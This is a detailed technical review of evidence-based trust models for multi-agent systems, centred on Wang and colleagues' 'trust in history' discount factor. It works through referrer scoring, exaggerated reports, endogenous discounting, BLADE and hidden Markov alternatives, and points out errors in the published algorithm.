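Hang and colleagues tested Max-Certainty in a small network where one client rated one provider through ten recommenders and eight witnesses with direct experience. Half of each group was malicious and reported the opposite of the truth, for instance about 1 good outcome in 20 for a perfect provider. The provider alternated between perfect and useless service every two rounds, so its average rate was about 0.5. Over 20 rounds, the client's mean estimate was 0.51 with Max-Certainty, 0.54 with Linear and 0.76 with a version based on Jøsang's certainty. The first two estimates barely differ, and always answering 0.5, without using any reports, would have matched them. Hang and colleagues concede that their model showed little experimental advantage in handling conflicting evidence.

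Wang and colleagues then compared the scores on referrers whose accuracy varied over 100 steps. At each step, the evaluator received a report and carried out 50 transactions with the provider. Some referrers were reliable 90% of the time, some alternated, some turned bad halfway, and others drifted or behaved at random. The evaluator tried every discount factor from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.01. Average was not best in every case, and Wang and colleagues describe the differences in prediction error as not significant. They attribute this to the weight w, which every method in the comparison used and which already reduces the effect of uncertain reports.

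A further simulation had two referrers and a provider with a constant success rate of 0.90. One referrer was good throughout, and the other turned bad after 50 steps. The evaluator's estimate of the provider was correct until the change, then fell to about 0.71, recovered to about 0.88 within roughly five steps, and slowly returned to 0.90. Its trust in the corrupted referrer had risen from 0.90 to 0.98 before the change, then dropped to 0.15 in about ten steps, while its trust in the good referrer rose to nearly 1.

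This shows that the update can isolate a bad referrer quickly when the evaluator can check reports against its own experience. But an evaluator needs referrers most for providers it has not tried, and here it judged the referrers using its own experience with the provider they described. Hang and colleagues also used a single provider, as did the comparison of changing referrers. None of these experiments tested whether the trust a referrer earns by reporting on one provider improves estimates of another.

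### Exaggerated evidence

A referrer can mislead without misstating the success rate. If it has seen four good outcomes and one bad one but reports 40 good and 10 bad, written (40, 10), the rate is still 0.80, but the evaluator will give the report more influence than it deserves. Wang and colleagues want their score to detect this kind of exaggeration. They criticise Max-Certainty because, when the evaluator has seen (2, 1), the method gives reports of (5, 5) and (1000, 1000) the same score of 0.84, then gives the second more credit because its certainty is higher.

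Average does worse on the paper's own example, scoring (5, 5) at 0.78 and (1000, 1000) at 0.83. The same happens when the reported rate is right. The table shows reports on a provider whose observed rate is 0.80. Its last two columns give the amounts added to the referrer's record, before the evaluator multiplies both by its own certainty.

| Report | Average | Certainty of report | Added to good count | Added to bad count |
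|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| (40, 10) | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| (400, 100) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

A referrer that multiplies its evidence by ten doubles the credit it receives and nearly halves the blame, because inflating the evidence shrinks v, the spread of the report's curve, and a smaller v always raises the score. If the stated rate is correct, inflation also brings m closer to the observed rate. This kind of exaggeration does not affect the other three scores, since each gives a report with exactly the right rate a score of 1.

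Yet Wang and colleagues report the opposite result from a simulation. Their simulated referrer, Rumor, gives accurate reports for 50 steps and then exaggerates its evidence, for example from (4, 1) to (40, 10). With λ = 0.8, trust in Rumor fell under Average but not under the other methods. The printed formula can't produce that fall if the exaggerated reports keep the correct rate. Either the simulated reports distorted the rate too, or the simulation used a different formula.

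In the simulation with two referrers, the corrupted referrer must have lied about the provider's success rate. Trust in it could drop to 0.15 only if its reports put that rate at about 0.05 or less, when the true rate was 0.90. So although Wang and colleagues describe the simulation as a test of exaggerated evidence, it doesn't settle how trust responds to exaggeration alone.

Their result for a second invented referrer, Honest, does agree with the formulas. Honest has almost no experience for the first 50 steps, so it gives neutral reports of low certainty. If it reports (0.1, 0.1) on a provider that the evaluator has found to succeed 40 times in 50, Max-Certainty scores the report at practically 0 and Average scores it at 0.59. Each such report carries little weight, but under Max-Certainty enough of them drag the referrer's rating down to practically 0. Under Average, the rating stays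 near the middle until Honest has something to report.

Exaggeration could be penalised with a proper scoring rule, a scoring method under which a referrer expects its best score when it reports exactly what it believes. One such rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what then happened. For a batch of r good and s bad outcomes, that probability is

P = C(r + s, r) × B(r + r′ + 1, s + s′ + 1) / B(r′ + 1, s′ + 1)

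where C(r + s, r) counts the orders in which the outcomes could have come, and B(a, b) is the area under xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹ between 0 and 1. A narrow belief curve concentrates its probability on few results, so it gains when it is right and loses when it is wrong.

| Good outcomes in the next 50 | Probability under (4, 1) | Probability under (40, 10) | Change in log score from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
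| 40 | 0.046 | 0.099 | +0.77 |
| 30 | 0.030 | 0.008 | −1.28 |
| 25 | 0.019 | 0.0006 | −3.46 |

The exaggerated report scores better when the batch holds between 35 and 45 good outcomes, which a referrer that has seen only (4, 1) should expect about 48% of the time. The gains are modest and the losses can be large, so exaggeration lowers the referrer's score on average. An evaluator has to score whole batches to penalize exaggeration this way, because the probability of a single outcome depends only on m, not on how much evidence the referrer had.

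The log score doesn't lie between 0 and 1, so it can't simply replace q in the update. If agents do not respond to rewards, as Wang and colleagues assume, the incentive to exaggerate would not matter. The measurement error would remain, because a referrer may unintentionally overstate or understate its evidence.

### Discounting and summing reports

After rating its referrers, the evaluator has to combine their reports into an estimate. Wang and colleagues do this with two operations from earlier work. The first scales down the evidence in each report according to trust in its source, and the second adds up the results.

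To shrink a report, the evaluator splits each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Belief is the certainty times the success rate, disbelief is the certainty times the failure rate, and uncertainty is the remainder. The evaluator then multiplies the report's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the referrer, and adds the amount this removes to the report's uncertainty.

Under Jøsang's definition of certainty, a referrer with a record of (8, 2) has a belief of 8/12, or 0.67. Its report of (40, 10) has a belief of 0.77 and a disbelief of 0.19. Multiplying both by 0.67 reduces them to 0.51 and 0.13, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.36. Converted back into counts, the discounted report is (2.86, 0.71). The ratio of good to bad outcomes is the same, but the fifty reported outcomes count as fewer than four. If the evaluator adds these to its own record of (2, 1), the total is (4.86,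 1.71), and its estimate rises from 0.67 to 0.74.

This step limits exaggeration in a way the accuracy score does not. The certainty of the shrunken report can't exceed the evaluator's belief in the referrer, however much evidence the referrer claims. A report from a referrer with a record of (8, 2) can count for at most 4 outcomes, while one from a referrer with a record of (98, 2) can count for as many as 49.

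The total across referrers has no limit. Even a newcomer at (1, 1) can contribute up to 0.67 of an outcome, so a hundred new accounts could contribute up to 67 outcomes, which is one reason fake ratings are a problem in public registries. The sum is also valid only if the reports are independent. If two referrers rely on the same witness, the evaluator counts that witness's evidence twice.

Some earlier trust models had methods for updating trust in referrers, although Wang and colleagues say that none had a principled one. *On Handling Inaccurate Witness Reports* (2005) describes a method that detects inaccurate reports and lowers the witness's credibility, so that its later reports count for less. *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, by Teacy, Patel and colleagues, presents a similar method, TRAVOS, for systems in which agents may gain by giving false accounts of one another. TRAVOS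 divides the range of success rates into intervals, calculates the probability that a report is accurate, and reduces the report's influence accordingly. Wang and colleagues object that the designer must choose the number of intervals, that the measure has the same weakness as Sensitivity when evidence is plentiful, and that TRAVOS assumes agents never change.

### What a doubtful report should do to a belief

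Shrinking the counts is a convenient approximation, but it doesn't follow from the probability model behind them. Muller and Schweitzer's *On Beta Models with Trust Chains* starts with a referrer that either passes on its true history or invents one. What the evaluator should conclude then depends on how the referrer invents. If liars report the opposite of what they have seen, a doubtful report of (40, 10) is partly evidence of a bad provider, but if they stay close to the truth, it is still good evidence of a good one. Muller and Schweitzer prove that no one can calculate the right conclusion without some assumption about how referrers lie, and recommend that designers state theirs openly.

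The simplest assumption is that invented reports carry no information. The evaluator's belief about the provider is then a mixture of two curves, the one the report implies and the flat line of ignorance. For a referrer with x accurate and y inaccurate reports on its record, the mixture is

(x + 1)/(x + y + 2) × (the report's curve) + (y + 1)/(x + y + 2) × (the flat line)

Such a mixture is never a beta distribution unless the referrer always lies or always tells the truth, so no evidence pair can represent it in any other case. Muller and Schweitzer conclude that TRAVOS and Jøsang's subjective logic depart from the model they are based on. The same applies to the operations Wang and colleagues use, because they also turn every doubtful report into an evidence pair.

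The difference between the two methods becomes clear when the evaluator's own experience conflicts with the report. Suppose again that the referrer's record is (8, 2) and its report is (40, 10). The table compares them before and after the evaluator sees ten outcomes of its own, with Laplace's formula applied to the summed counts.

| Evaluator's own outcomes | Weight on the report's curve | Estimate from the mixture | Estimate from shrinking and summing |
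|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 2 good, 8 bad | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

With eight failures in ten, the evaluator in the mixture model concludes that the referrer almost certainly invented the report, and its estimate is close to the 0.25 it would have reached without the report. With shrinking and summing, the report keeps the weight it had before the failures, and the estimate is still 0.38. However, each new report can double the number of curves the evaluator has to keep in the mixture model.

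### Rejecting reports because they disagree

Many systems handle conflicting reports with an additional rule that removes or gives less weight to those that look out of line. Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations* that this is a mistake. They criticize endogenous discounting, where the evaluator discounts a report because it deviates from other reports or from the evaluator's own experience of the same provider. They do not object to exogenous discounting, where the evaluator discounts a report because its source has proved unreliable.

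The argument rests on a proof that evidence can be evaluated one piece at a time. As long as agents don't collude, the correct belief given all the evidence is the product of the beliefs that each piece would justify alone, corrected so that the starting belief counts only once. The evaluator doesn't need to test whether a report conforms to the others, either when interpreting it alone or when multiplying the beliefs together.

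Muller and colleagues accept that a deviant report is more likely to be a lie, but the multiplication already accounts for this, as it did when it lowered the weight of the report above from 0.75 to 0.01. An evaluator that also filters out the report counts the disagreement twice and becomes too confident in its initial belief.

They illustrate this with a provider whose quality lies in one of ten bands. Each recommender names the right band half the time and otherwise a wrong one at random. The filter rejects any report whose band has less than a 5% chance of being right, given what the evaluator believes at that point. If reports of 0.04 and 0.07 arrive first, the filter rejects one of 0.72. But if the evaluator begins with an interaction of quality 0.76 and a report of 0.43, the filter rejects 0.04 and 0.07 and accepts 0.72. The first two reports name the same wrong band once in 36 cases.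 After that, the evaluator tends to reject accurate reports, and its error grows exponentially with the number of reports.

Muller and colleagues compared the profits of an evaluator that filtered recommendations, one that did not, and one that ignored all recommendations over 10,000 simulated cases. With ten recommendations, the filter rejected correct ones in 15 to 20% of cases, but it changed the evaluator's decision in no more than about 10%. Filtering was slightly less profitable than not filtering, but much more profitable than ignoring all recommendations.

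Muller and colleagues include Wang and colleagues' model among those that the fallacy can enter in subtle ways, because it mainly aims to find out how reliable the referrer is. The update is sound if the evaluator gives less weight to a referrer's reports about some providers because of its mistakes about others. It is circular if the evaluator lowers a referrer's rating for disagreeing with it about one provider, then uses the lower rating to dismiss the referrer's report on that same provider. In the simulations with a single provider, the update is circular.

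Collusion weakens the proof because reports from a coalition are not independent, so the evaluator can't interpret them one at a time. Muller and colleagues show that even then, the evaluator should not dismiss reports merely because they conflict with its own experience. Comparing reports with one another might help, but a large enough coalition can make the honest reports look deviant. Muller and colleagues recommend clustering methods that look for coalitions directly.

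*A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* proves a more general limit on models that both pass on reports and add up evidence. Their ratings can't match the beliefs of any consistent reasoner if uncertainty is greatest when there is no evidence, never rises as evidence comes in, and depends in the natural way on trust in the source. The proof combines many reports that contradict one another so thoroughly that the reasoner's beliefs return to where they began, although under these conditions its uncertainty should have fallen. The result doesn't strictly apply to Wang and Singh's measure of certainty, because conflicting evidence can lower it, but their method of combining reports is still inconsistent, as the mixture example shows.

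### Learning what a referrer's reports mean

Discounting a report, even correctly, loses information if the source is wrong in a consistent way. A referrer that always reports the opposite of the truth is as useful as an honest one to an agent that knows this. *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) proposes BLADE, a model that learns such patterns. For each adviser, the buyer estimates the probability of every possible rating given what the seller actually did, then uses those probabilities to infer the seller's conduct from new ratings.

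In one example of BLADE, a buyer has dealt with one seller ten times and received nine deliveries on time. An adviser rates the same seller "unsatisfied" nine times and "satisfied" once. The buyer then asks about a seller it doesn't know, and the adviser answers "satisfied" nine times out of ten. BLADE infers that the second seller is usually late.

For a simplified calculation, suppose all the first seller's deliveries were on time. By Laplace's formula, the chance that this adviser says "satisfied" after a punctual delivery is 2/12, or 0.17. The buyer knows nothing about how the adviser rates late deliveries, so it sets the chance of "satisfied" after a late one at 0.50. If late and punctual deliveries were equally likely beforehand, a single "satisfied" raises the probability that the delivery was late to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.17) = 0.75. For an adviser that rates at random, the two chances would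 be equal, so its ratings would not change the buyer's belief. BLADE therefore needs no separate rule to detect or discount unreliable advisers.

The buyer also doesn't need to know whether the adviser is lying or has different tastes. An adviser who cares only about the condition of the goods may give the highest ratings to sellers that pack carefully and ship late, and the buyer can still use the correlation between high ratings and late shipping. Regan and colleagues report that BLADE estimated sellers' properties with a lower average error than either TRAVOS or a version of the Beta Reputation System that discards ratings far from the majority.

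The exact calculation produces a mixture that grows with every rating, as it did for Muller and Schweitzer. Regan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single distribution that has the same mean. This makes later estimates approximate, because the replacement can have a different spread, which affects how far the next rating moves the estimate. They nevertheless regard the replacement as exact for their purposes, because their estimates use only means.

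BLADE also needs more experience than a single score does. The buyer can learn an adviser's habits only from sellers that both have dealt with, and must learn them separately for each combination of seller properties. Three properties with five possible values each make 125 combinations per adviser. An adviser may also be consistent about every seller except the one it colludes with, and the buyer will then misread its ratings of that seller. Regan and colleagues expect other advisers' ratings to outweigh these, but that holds only if most of those advisers are not part of the same scheme.

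## Setting the discount factor from the record itself

An evaluator that has dealt with a provider before can also draw on its own earlier record of that provider. Wang and colleagues imagine a "ghost" referrer that reports this record whenever a new batch of outcomes arrives. The evaluator scores the report against the new batch, keeps a running rating of the ghost as it would for any referrer, and uses that rating, called trust in history, as the discount factor λ. If the old record has usually matched later outcomes, λ is high and the evaluator keeps most of the record.

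The same group had earlier set the factor by hand. In one experiment by Hang and colleagues, four of eight recommenders turned malicious halfway through, and the client tried λ values of 1, 0.6 and 0.2. With λ = 1, its rating of a recommender that had turned malicious fell only to about 0.5 by the end. With 0.6, the rating fell faster and much lower. With 0.2, it fell fastest, but the client held so little evidence that its certainty stayed low throughout. The group planned to look for a formula for the best value. Trust in history rests on the intuition that a record should be weighted by how accurate it has been. Nobody derived it by minimising an error, so it is not the formula they planned to find.

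### The update, line by line

Let (r′, s′) be the old record of the provider and (r, s) the new batch. The evaluator also keeps a pair (g, b), which counts how well and how badly its old records have predicted new batches. This pair starts at (0.9, 0.1), so λ starts at 0.90. With each batch the evaluator does the following:

1. It computes the success rate in the new batch, α = r/(r + s).
2. It computes the certainty of the new batch, c, and of the old record, c′, using Wang and Singh's measure.
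3. It scores the old record against the new batch with the Average score, which is 1 minus the typical distance between α and the rates that the old record makes plausible. The result is q.
4. It adds c × c′ × q to g and c × c′ × (1 − q) to b.
5. It sets λ = g/(g + b).
6. It replaces the old record with (r + λr′, s + λs′).

The first batch does not change λ, because an empty record has a certainty of 0. After that, a surprising batch enters the record at full weight and lowers λ, which the evaluator then applies to the older evidence.

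### Errors in the printed algorithm

In step 4 of the algorithm, Wang and colleagues add the share 1 − q to the good count and q to the bad one, in both the journal article and the preprint. This is the reverse of what their description requires, since they write that trust in history rises when current behaviour is close to past behaviour. Anyone who implements the algorithm as published will therefore get a different result from the one they describe.

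The error is serious because an evaluator following the printed text would forget steady providers fastest. Suppose the first batch from a provider is (40, 10). If the second is also (40, 10), q is 0.94 and the printed lines lower λ from 0.90 to 0.61. If the second is (25, 25) instead, q is 0.71, but λ ends higher, at 0.70.

The labels are also inconsistent. The diagram of the method uses (r′, s′) for past evidence, while the prose beside the algorithm uses it for the current batch. Only the diagram fits the last step, which multiplies (r′, s′) by λ. If the prose were right, the evaluator would keep all of its old evidence and discount the new. For (40, 10) followed by (25, 25), it would estimate 0.66, slightly above the 0.65 from plain counting.

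An earlier version in Wang's 2009 dissertation, *Evidence-Based Trust in Distributed Agent Systems*, supports the reading above. It adds q to the good count and 1 − q to the bad count, and the evaluator discounts past evidence rather than new evidence. The dissertation may also explain the slip, because one of its formulas for q omits the "1 minus" and so measures error instead of accuracy. With that q, adding 1 − q to the good count would be right.

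The earlier version also leaves q unweighted by certainty and multiplies past evidence by the evaluator's belief in its history, which is the rating times its certainty. With a starting pair of (0.9, 0.1), that belief would be about 0.2 after the second batch in the example, so the evaluator would drop about four fifths of its old evidence. The journal version multiplies by the rating alone, so new providers keep most of their record.

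Wang and colleagues also use β, their symbol for the fixed factor, inconsistently. In their Amazon test, a β of 0.9 keeps 90% of older ratings. In their description of the simulations, a β of 0 means keeping everything, but the formula there multiplies the old counts by β, so a value of 0 would erase them. In the results below, λ is the share kept.

### A drop from 0.80 to 0.50

The case of (40, 10) followed by (25, 25) is the example that Wang and colleagues use to introduce their comparison, though they do not carry it through. The new batch has α = 0.50. The old record has a mean of m = 41/52 = 0.788 and a variance of v = 0.0031, so

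q = 1 − √((0.50 − 0.788)² + 0.0031) = 0.71

The two certainties are 0.73 and 0.68, and their product is 0.50. The pair (g, b) therefore changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (1.25, 0.25), and λ falls from 0.90 to 0.84. The new record is (25 + 0.84 × 40, 25 + 0.84 × 10), or about (58.4, 33.4), and the estimate is 0.64.

Plain counting gives 0.65, so the adjustment has barely changed the estimate. If the provider stays at 0.50, the estimate falls to 0.58 after one more batch and 0.56 after two, compared with 0.60 and 0.575 for plain counting. A fixed λ of 0.5 per batch would have reached 0.60 immediately and 0.54 one batch later.

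Because of how q is scaled, the old record still gets a q of 0.71 after the provider's rate drops by 30 percentage points, which is a serious loss for anyone relying on that provider. The rate has to change by about half its range before q falls below 0.5. Since λ is a running average of q, it stays above 0.7 for most providers, whatever they do.

### A long good record followed by failure

The evaluator discounts a referrer's record at every update, but it never discounts g and b, the record that sets λ. Both values only grow, so the longer the provider has been steady, the less any new batch can change their ratio.

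The table shows a provider that delivers batches of 50 good outcomes and then batches of 50 bad ones. The last two columns give the number of bad batches the evaluator must see before its estimate falls to 0.50.

| Good batches before the reversal | λ before | λ after one bad batch | Estimate after one bad batch | Bad batches needed | Bad batches needed, plain counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
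| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 5 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 16 | 50 |

After fifty good batches, g is about 45. A batch that contradicts the record completely, with fifty failures in a row, adds only 0.9 to b and lowers λ from 0.995 to 0.98. The evaluator still expects the next outcome to be good with a probability of 0.98. Its estimate drops below 0.50 only after 800 consecutive failures, compared with 350 under a fixed λ of 0.9 per batch.

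So the method reacts quickly to new providers and slowly to old ones. SPORAS has much the same weakness with its top-rated users.

The last row of the table is Damping, a test case from Wang and colleagues that represents a scam artist who builds up a reputation and then cheats. They report that certainty "drops dramatically" when the provider turns bad, partly because the evidence now conflicts and partly because the evaluator heavily discounts the old evidence. The formulas do not produce this drop. Certainty would fall from above 0.99 to 0.98 after the first bad batch and reach its lowest point, about 0.87, some twenty batches later. The simulation may have used a version in which g and b fade or the batches carry different weights, but the article gives no way to tell.

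Letting g and b fade would help. If the evaluator multiplied both by 0.8 before each update, its estimate would fall below 0.50 after six bad batches instead of sixteen. But 0.8 is a discount factor, and somebody would have to choose it.

### Six kinds of provider

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six behaviour profiles. At each step the profile sets the chance of a good outcome, and the client then carries out 50 transactions.

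| Profile | Chance of a good outcome at each step | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 in 90% of steps, 0 in the rest | Amazon seller |
| Periodic | 1 for two steps, 0 for two steps, and so on | Restaurant with different staff at lunch and dinner |
| Damping | 1 in the first half, 0 in the second | Scam artist |
| Random | Any value from 0 to 1, drawn afresh | Stock market |
| Random Walk | The previous value plus a random change | Flight prices |
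| Momentum | As Random Walk, plus a share of the last change | Flight prices |

The evaluation compared trust in history with keeping all past evidence and with every fixed discount factor from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It scored each method by the average absolute gap between the predicted success rate and the actual rate in the next batch.

The paper's hypothesis was that trust in history would predict no worse than existing approaches, without tuning. The paper reports that it beat every fixed factor on the Probability profile. Among the fixed factors, those that discounted old evidence quickly did best on Damping, Random Walk and Momentum, while those that kept a long record did best on Random. On Periodic, every method had an error of about 0.5. The paper concedes that trust in history is not always the most accurate method, but recommends it because nobody can know in advance which profile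 a provider follows.

For Damping, an evaluator that sets the discount factor from the record does considerably worse than one that knows the best fixed factor in advance. By the formulas, the average error over 100 steps is about 0.35 if the evaluator keeps everything (plain counting), 0.16 with trust in history, and 0.01 if it looks only at the latest batch, which is the best fixed factor here. Trust in history is still a worthwhile improvement on plain counting, since it cuts the error by about half.

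The win on Probability is puzzling. Here each batch is entirely good or entirely bad, and independent of the batches before it. With a fixed λ, the prediction is a weighted average of past batches, so its mean is 0.90 whatever λ is. If the next batch is good, the prediction is on average 0.10 too low, and if it is bad, 0.90 too high. The expected error is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

for every fixed factor. Any differences among them in a simulation are luck.

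Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage of trust in history to the evaluator forgetting more after a bad batch, then less once the provider behaves predictably again. But forgetting more at that point gives the bad batch extra weight even though the next batch has a 90% chance of being good, which should make the predictions slightly worse. With the counts swapped, as in the printed algorithm, the predictions would be slightly better. The reported advantage is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism.

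The error measure adds to the difficulty because averaging absolute errors favours predicting the most common result over predicting the true probability. On this profile, an evaluator that always predicted 1.0 would have an average error of 0.10, while one that predicted the true long-run rate of 0.90 would have 0.18. Squared errors would have favoured 0.90.

### Accuracy is not the same as the right weight

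Periodic shows what is wrong with using average accuracy as a discount factor. For a fixed λ, the expected error on this profile works out at

0.5 + 0.5 × λ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ²)

This is 0.50 at both ends and highest, at 0.60, when λ is 0.41. That agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that factors in the middle did worst. If the evaluator sets λ by trust in history, its old record will be wrong by about 0.6 on average, so q averages about 0.4 and λ settles at about 0.4, almost exactly the worst value.

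No discount factor does well on Periodic, which they reasonably dismiss as unrealistic because a provider would gain little from behaving that way. But the sequence repeats every four steps, so an evaluator that looked for a pattern could predict it perfectly.

Something similar happens on Random, but the error increases much less. The past doesn't help predict the next step, so the best guess is always 0.5, and the evaluator does best to average over the whole record. Trust in history instead gives a λ of roughly 0.7, because the old record keeps predicting the next step badly. The error is about 0.26 instead of 0.25.

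An old record may predict badly because the provider has changed or because the provider is erratic. The evaluator concludes in both cases that it should rely on recent outcomes, but they are a better guide only in the first. Consistent with this, ElSalamouny and colleagues found that the best λ for their least stable providers was close to 1, which gives old outcomes almost as much weight as recent ones. An evaluator could instead compare several values of λ by the probability each would have given to the outcomes that followed.

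### What the certainty shows

Wang and colleagues also claim that their method's certainty shows how changeable a provider is. A fixed factor discounts the same share of the evidence whether or not the evidence conflicts, but with trust in history, a changeable provider lowers λ, so the evaluator holds less evidence and its certainty falls. On Random and Periodic, they report lower certainty with trust in history than with the best fixed factor, and they suggest that a client could take low certainty as a warning and choose another provider.

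The formulas confirm this for Periodic. With λ at about 0.4, the evaluator keeps the equivalent of about 80 outcomes, and its certainty moves between about 0.75 and 0.81. If it kept only the latest batch, which is always unanimous, its certainty would be 0.91. If it kept all 5,000 outcomes, its certainty would be about 0.95 despite the conflict among them.

Certainty is an ambiguous warning sign. A perfectly steady provider with a success rate of 0.80 has a certainty of 0.73 after 50 outcomes and 0.80 after 100. A client that sees 0.78 can't tell whether the provider is new or has a long record but keeps changing its behavior. The client could distinguish them by λ, which would be above 0.9 for the new provider and 0.4 for the changing one. The evaluator should therefore report λ separately instead of folding it into the certainty.

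### The Amazon ratings

For their only test on real data, Wang and colleagues used manually collected ratings of five sellers on Amazon Marketplace. The sellers had 60, 107, 180, 235 and 452 ratings, 1,034 in all. They converted each rating, a whole number from 1 to 5, to a success rate of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and treated it as ten transactions, so that a 5 became (10, 0) and a 2 became (2.5, 7.5). They then predicted each rating from the earlier ones.

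They illustrate the task with a seller whose first four ratings are 3, 1, 2 and 4 and whose fifth is 3. A plain average predicts 2.50 and misses by 0.50. With λ = 0.9, the prediction is

(3 × 0.9³ + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.9 + 4)/(0.9³ + 0.9² + 0.9 + 1) = 2.56

which misses by 0.44. They don't work out trust in history for this seller, but the consistent version of the algorithm gives it easily enough. The second rating contradicts the first, and λ falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The third is close to the record so far, and λ recovers to 0.82. The fourth is a surprise again and takes λ to 0.77. The prediction is 2.65, which misses by 0.35.

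On the real ratings, the best fixed discount factor was 0.82, with an average error of 0.354. Nobody could have known this value beforehand, and finding it meant trying all the others on the same ratings. Trust in history needed no such search and had a slightly lower average error of 0.34.

The margin is about 4%, and Wang and colleagues give no results for individual sellers and no measure of chance variation. With about a thousand predictions, luck could move either average by nearly 0.01, though part of this would cancel because both methods were tested on the same ratings. If every prediction counted equally, the seller with 452 ratings supplied almost half the data. The comparison also appears to use a single fixed factor for all five sellers, while trust in history adapts to each. A fixed factor chosen separately for each seller would have been a stronger baseline.

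They tested no other adaptive method. They discuss a model by Vogiatzis, MacGillivray and Chli that also allows for changing providers, and object to its assumptions and the computation it needs, but they did not run it. They also left out simpler methods, one of which might have done best. Suppose, for simplicity, that customers gave only ones and fives. An average error of 0.35 on the scale from 0 to 1 would then mean that about 77% of the ratings were fives, and always predicting a five would have had an error of 0.23.

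That 77% also looks low for established sellers, which raises doubt about the scale used for the error. The article measures error in stars in its example but reports using a scale from 0 to 1 in the experiment. On the 0 to 1 scale, an error of 0.35 is 1.4 stars, which is poor for sellers that the article compares to its 90% reliable profile. If the error was instead 0.35 of a star, about 95% of the ratings would have been fives, which seems more plausible. Even then, always predicting a five would have done better, with an error of 0.19 of a star.

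### What the designer still sets

Trust in history removes the need to choose λ for providers, but the designer must choose several other settings instead, some of which matter as much as λ did.

The starting pair is (0.9, 0.1), which Wang and colleagues describe as trusting past experience with little confidence, though they also say a designer may choose any starting values that suit the system. For (40, 10) followed by (25, 25), their pair gives λ = 0.84. Starting at (9, 1), which has the same ratio but ten times the weight, gives 0.89. Starting at (1, 1), the pair they use for unknown referrers, gives 0.54. The starting pair matters less as batches accumulate, but most evaluators will know most providers for only a few batches.

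Batch size affects where λ settles, because the evaluator compares its old record with the success rate in the new batch, and in a small batch that rate is mostly noise. If a provider's true success rate stays at 0.80, the ideal λ is 1. With batches of 50, the batch rate typically differs from 0.80 by about 0.05, and λ settles at about 0.95. With batches of five, λ settles at about 0.8. If the evaluator updates after every outcome, the batch rate is always 0 or 1, and λ settles at little more than 0.5. The evaluator then keeps only as much evidence as two or three outcomes provide, although it may have used the provider thousands of times.

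All the simulations used batches of 50. Counting each rating as ten transactions had a similar effect in the Amazon test. If each rating had counted as one, the certainties would have been much smaller, and the second rating in the example above would have lowered λ to 0.89 instead of 0.80.

The measure of error inside q is a choice too. The square root of the average squared distance is common and convenient, as they say, but Wang had earlier used the average absolute distance divided by the largest possible distance. In the example with (25, 25), that measure would lower q from 0.71 to 0.42 and λ from 0.84 to 0.74, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either set of values.

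Wang and colleagues contrast their "principled" approach with the heuristics of earlier models, but later in the article they call their own updates heuristics and justify them by proving that they have desirable mathematical properties. The properties they prove are properties of q, such as that a larger error always brings a lower score. They prove nothing about λ, including whether an evaluator that uses q to set λ will predict better than one that doesn't.

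## Bayesian models of an agent whose behaviour changes

In a Bayesian model, the designer specifies how a provider may change from one outcome to the next, and Bayes' rule then determines how much each old outcome still counts. A discount factor, whether fixed or derived from past accuracy, also reduces the weight of old outcomes, but without a model of how providers change. Discounting is still common. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists sliding windows and forgetting factors as the methods that current trust models use for changing agents.

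Sassone, Krukow and Nielsen proposed hidden Markov models for agents whose behaviour changes in *Towards a Formal Framework for Computational Trust*. Their example is a network channel that forwards 95% of packets normally and 5% when overloaded, the same rates as the two-state provider of ElSalamouny and colleagues. The table gives three estimates of the chance that the channel forwards the next packet. The last column applies Bayes' rule to their model, assuming the channel starts in its normal state.

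| Packets so far | Full record, Laplace's formula | λ = 0.5 | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 forwarded, 2 dropped | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 2 more dropped | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 1 more forwarded | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

Sassone and colleagues call 0.25 a much better estimate than 0.79, because an overloaded channel would forward the next packet only 5% of the time. But after two drops the channel may have already recovered, or may never have been overloaded, so the correct estimate under their model is 0.44. If the channel later forwards a single packet, the estimate rises from 0.29 to 0.86, because an overloaded channel hardly ever forwards anything. A single drop after ten forwarded packets lowers the estimate only from 0.94 to 0.83. With a fixed λ, the estimate cannot respond this strongly to a forwarded packet and this weakly to a drop.

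### The two-step update

In a simple example, a provider succeeds 90% of the time when it is reliable and 20% of the time when it is not. Between outcomes, it switches state with probability h = 0.05. The evaluator tracks only its belief b that the provider is reliable, and updates it in two steps.

First it allows for a switch:

b′ = (1 − h) × b + h × (1 − b)

Then it weighs the outcome by how likely each state was to produce it:

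after a good outcome, b = 0.9b′ / (0.9b′ + 0.2(1 − b′))

after a bad outcome, b = 0.1b′ / (0.1b′ + 0.8(1 − b′))

Suppose the evaluator was certain that the provider was reliable at the last outcome. The switch step lowers its belief that the provider is still reliable to 0.95, and the provider then fails three times.

| Failure | Belief before it | Belief after it | Chance that the next outcome is good |
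|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Second | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Third | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Before the first failure, the chance of a good outcome was 0.865. To reproduce the last column by discounting, the evaluator would need λ = 0.78 for the first failure, 0.54 for the second and 0.70 for the third. The second failure has the largest effect because it occurs when the evaluator is least sure which state the provider is in.

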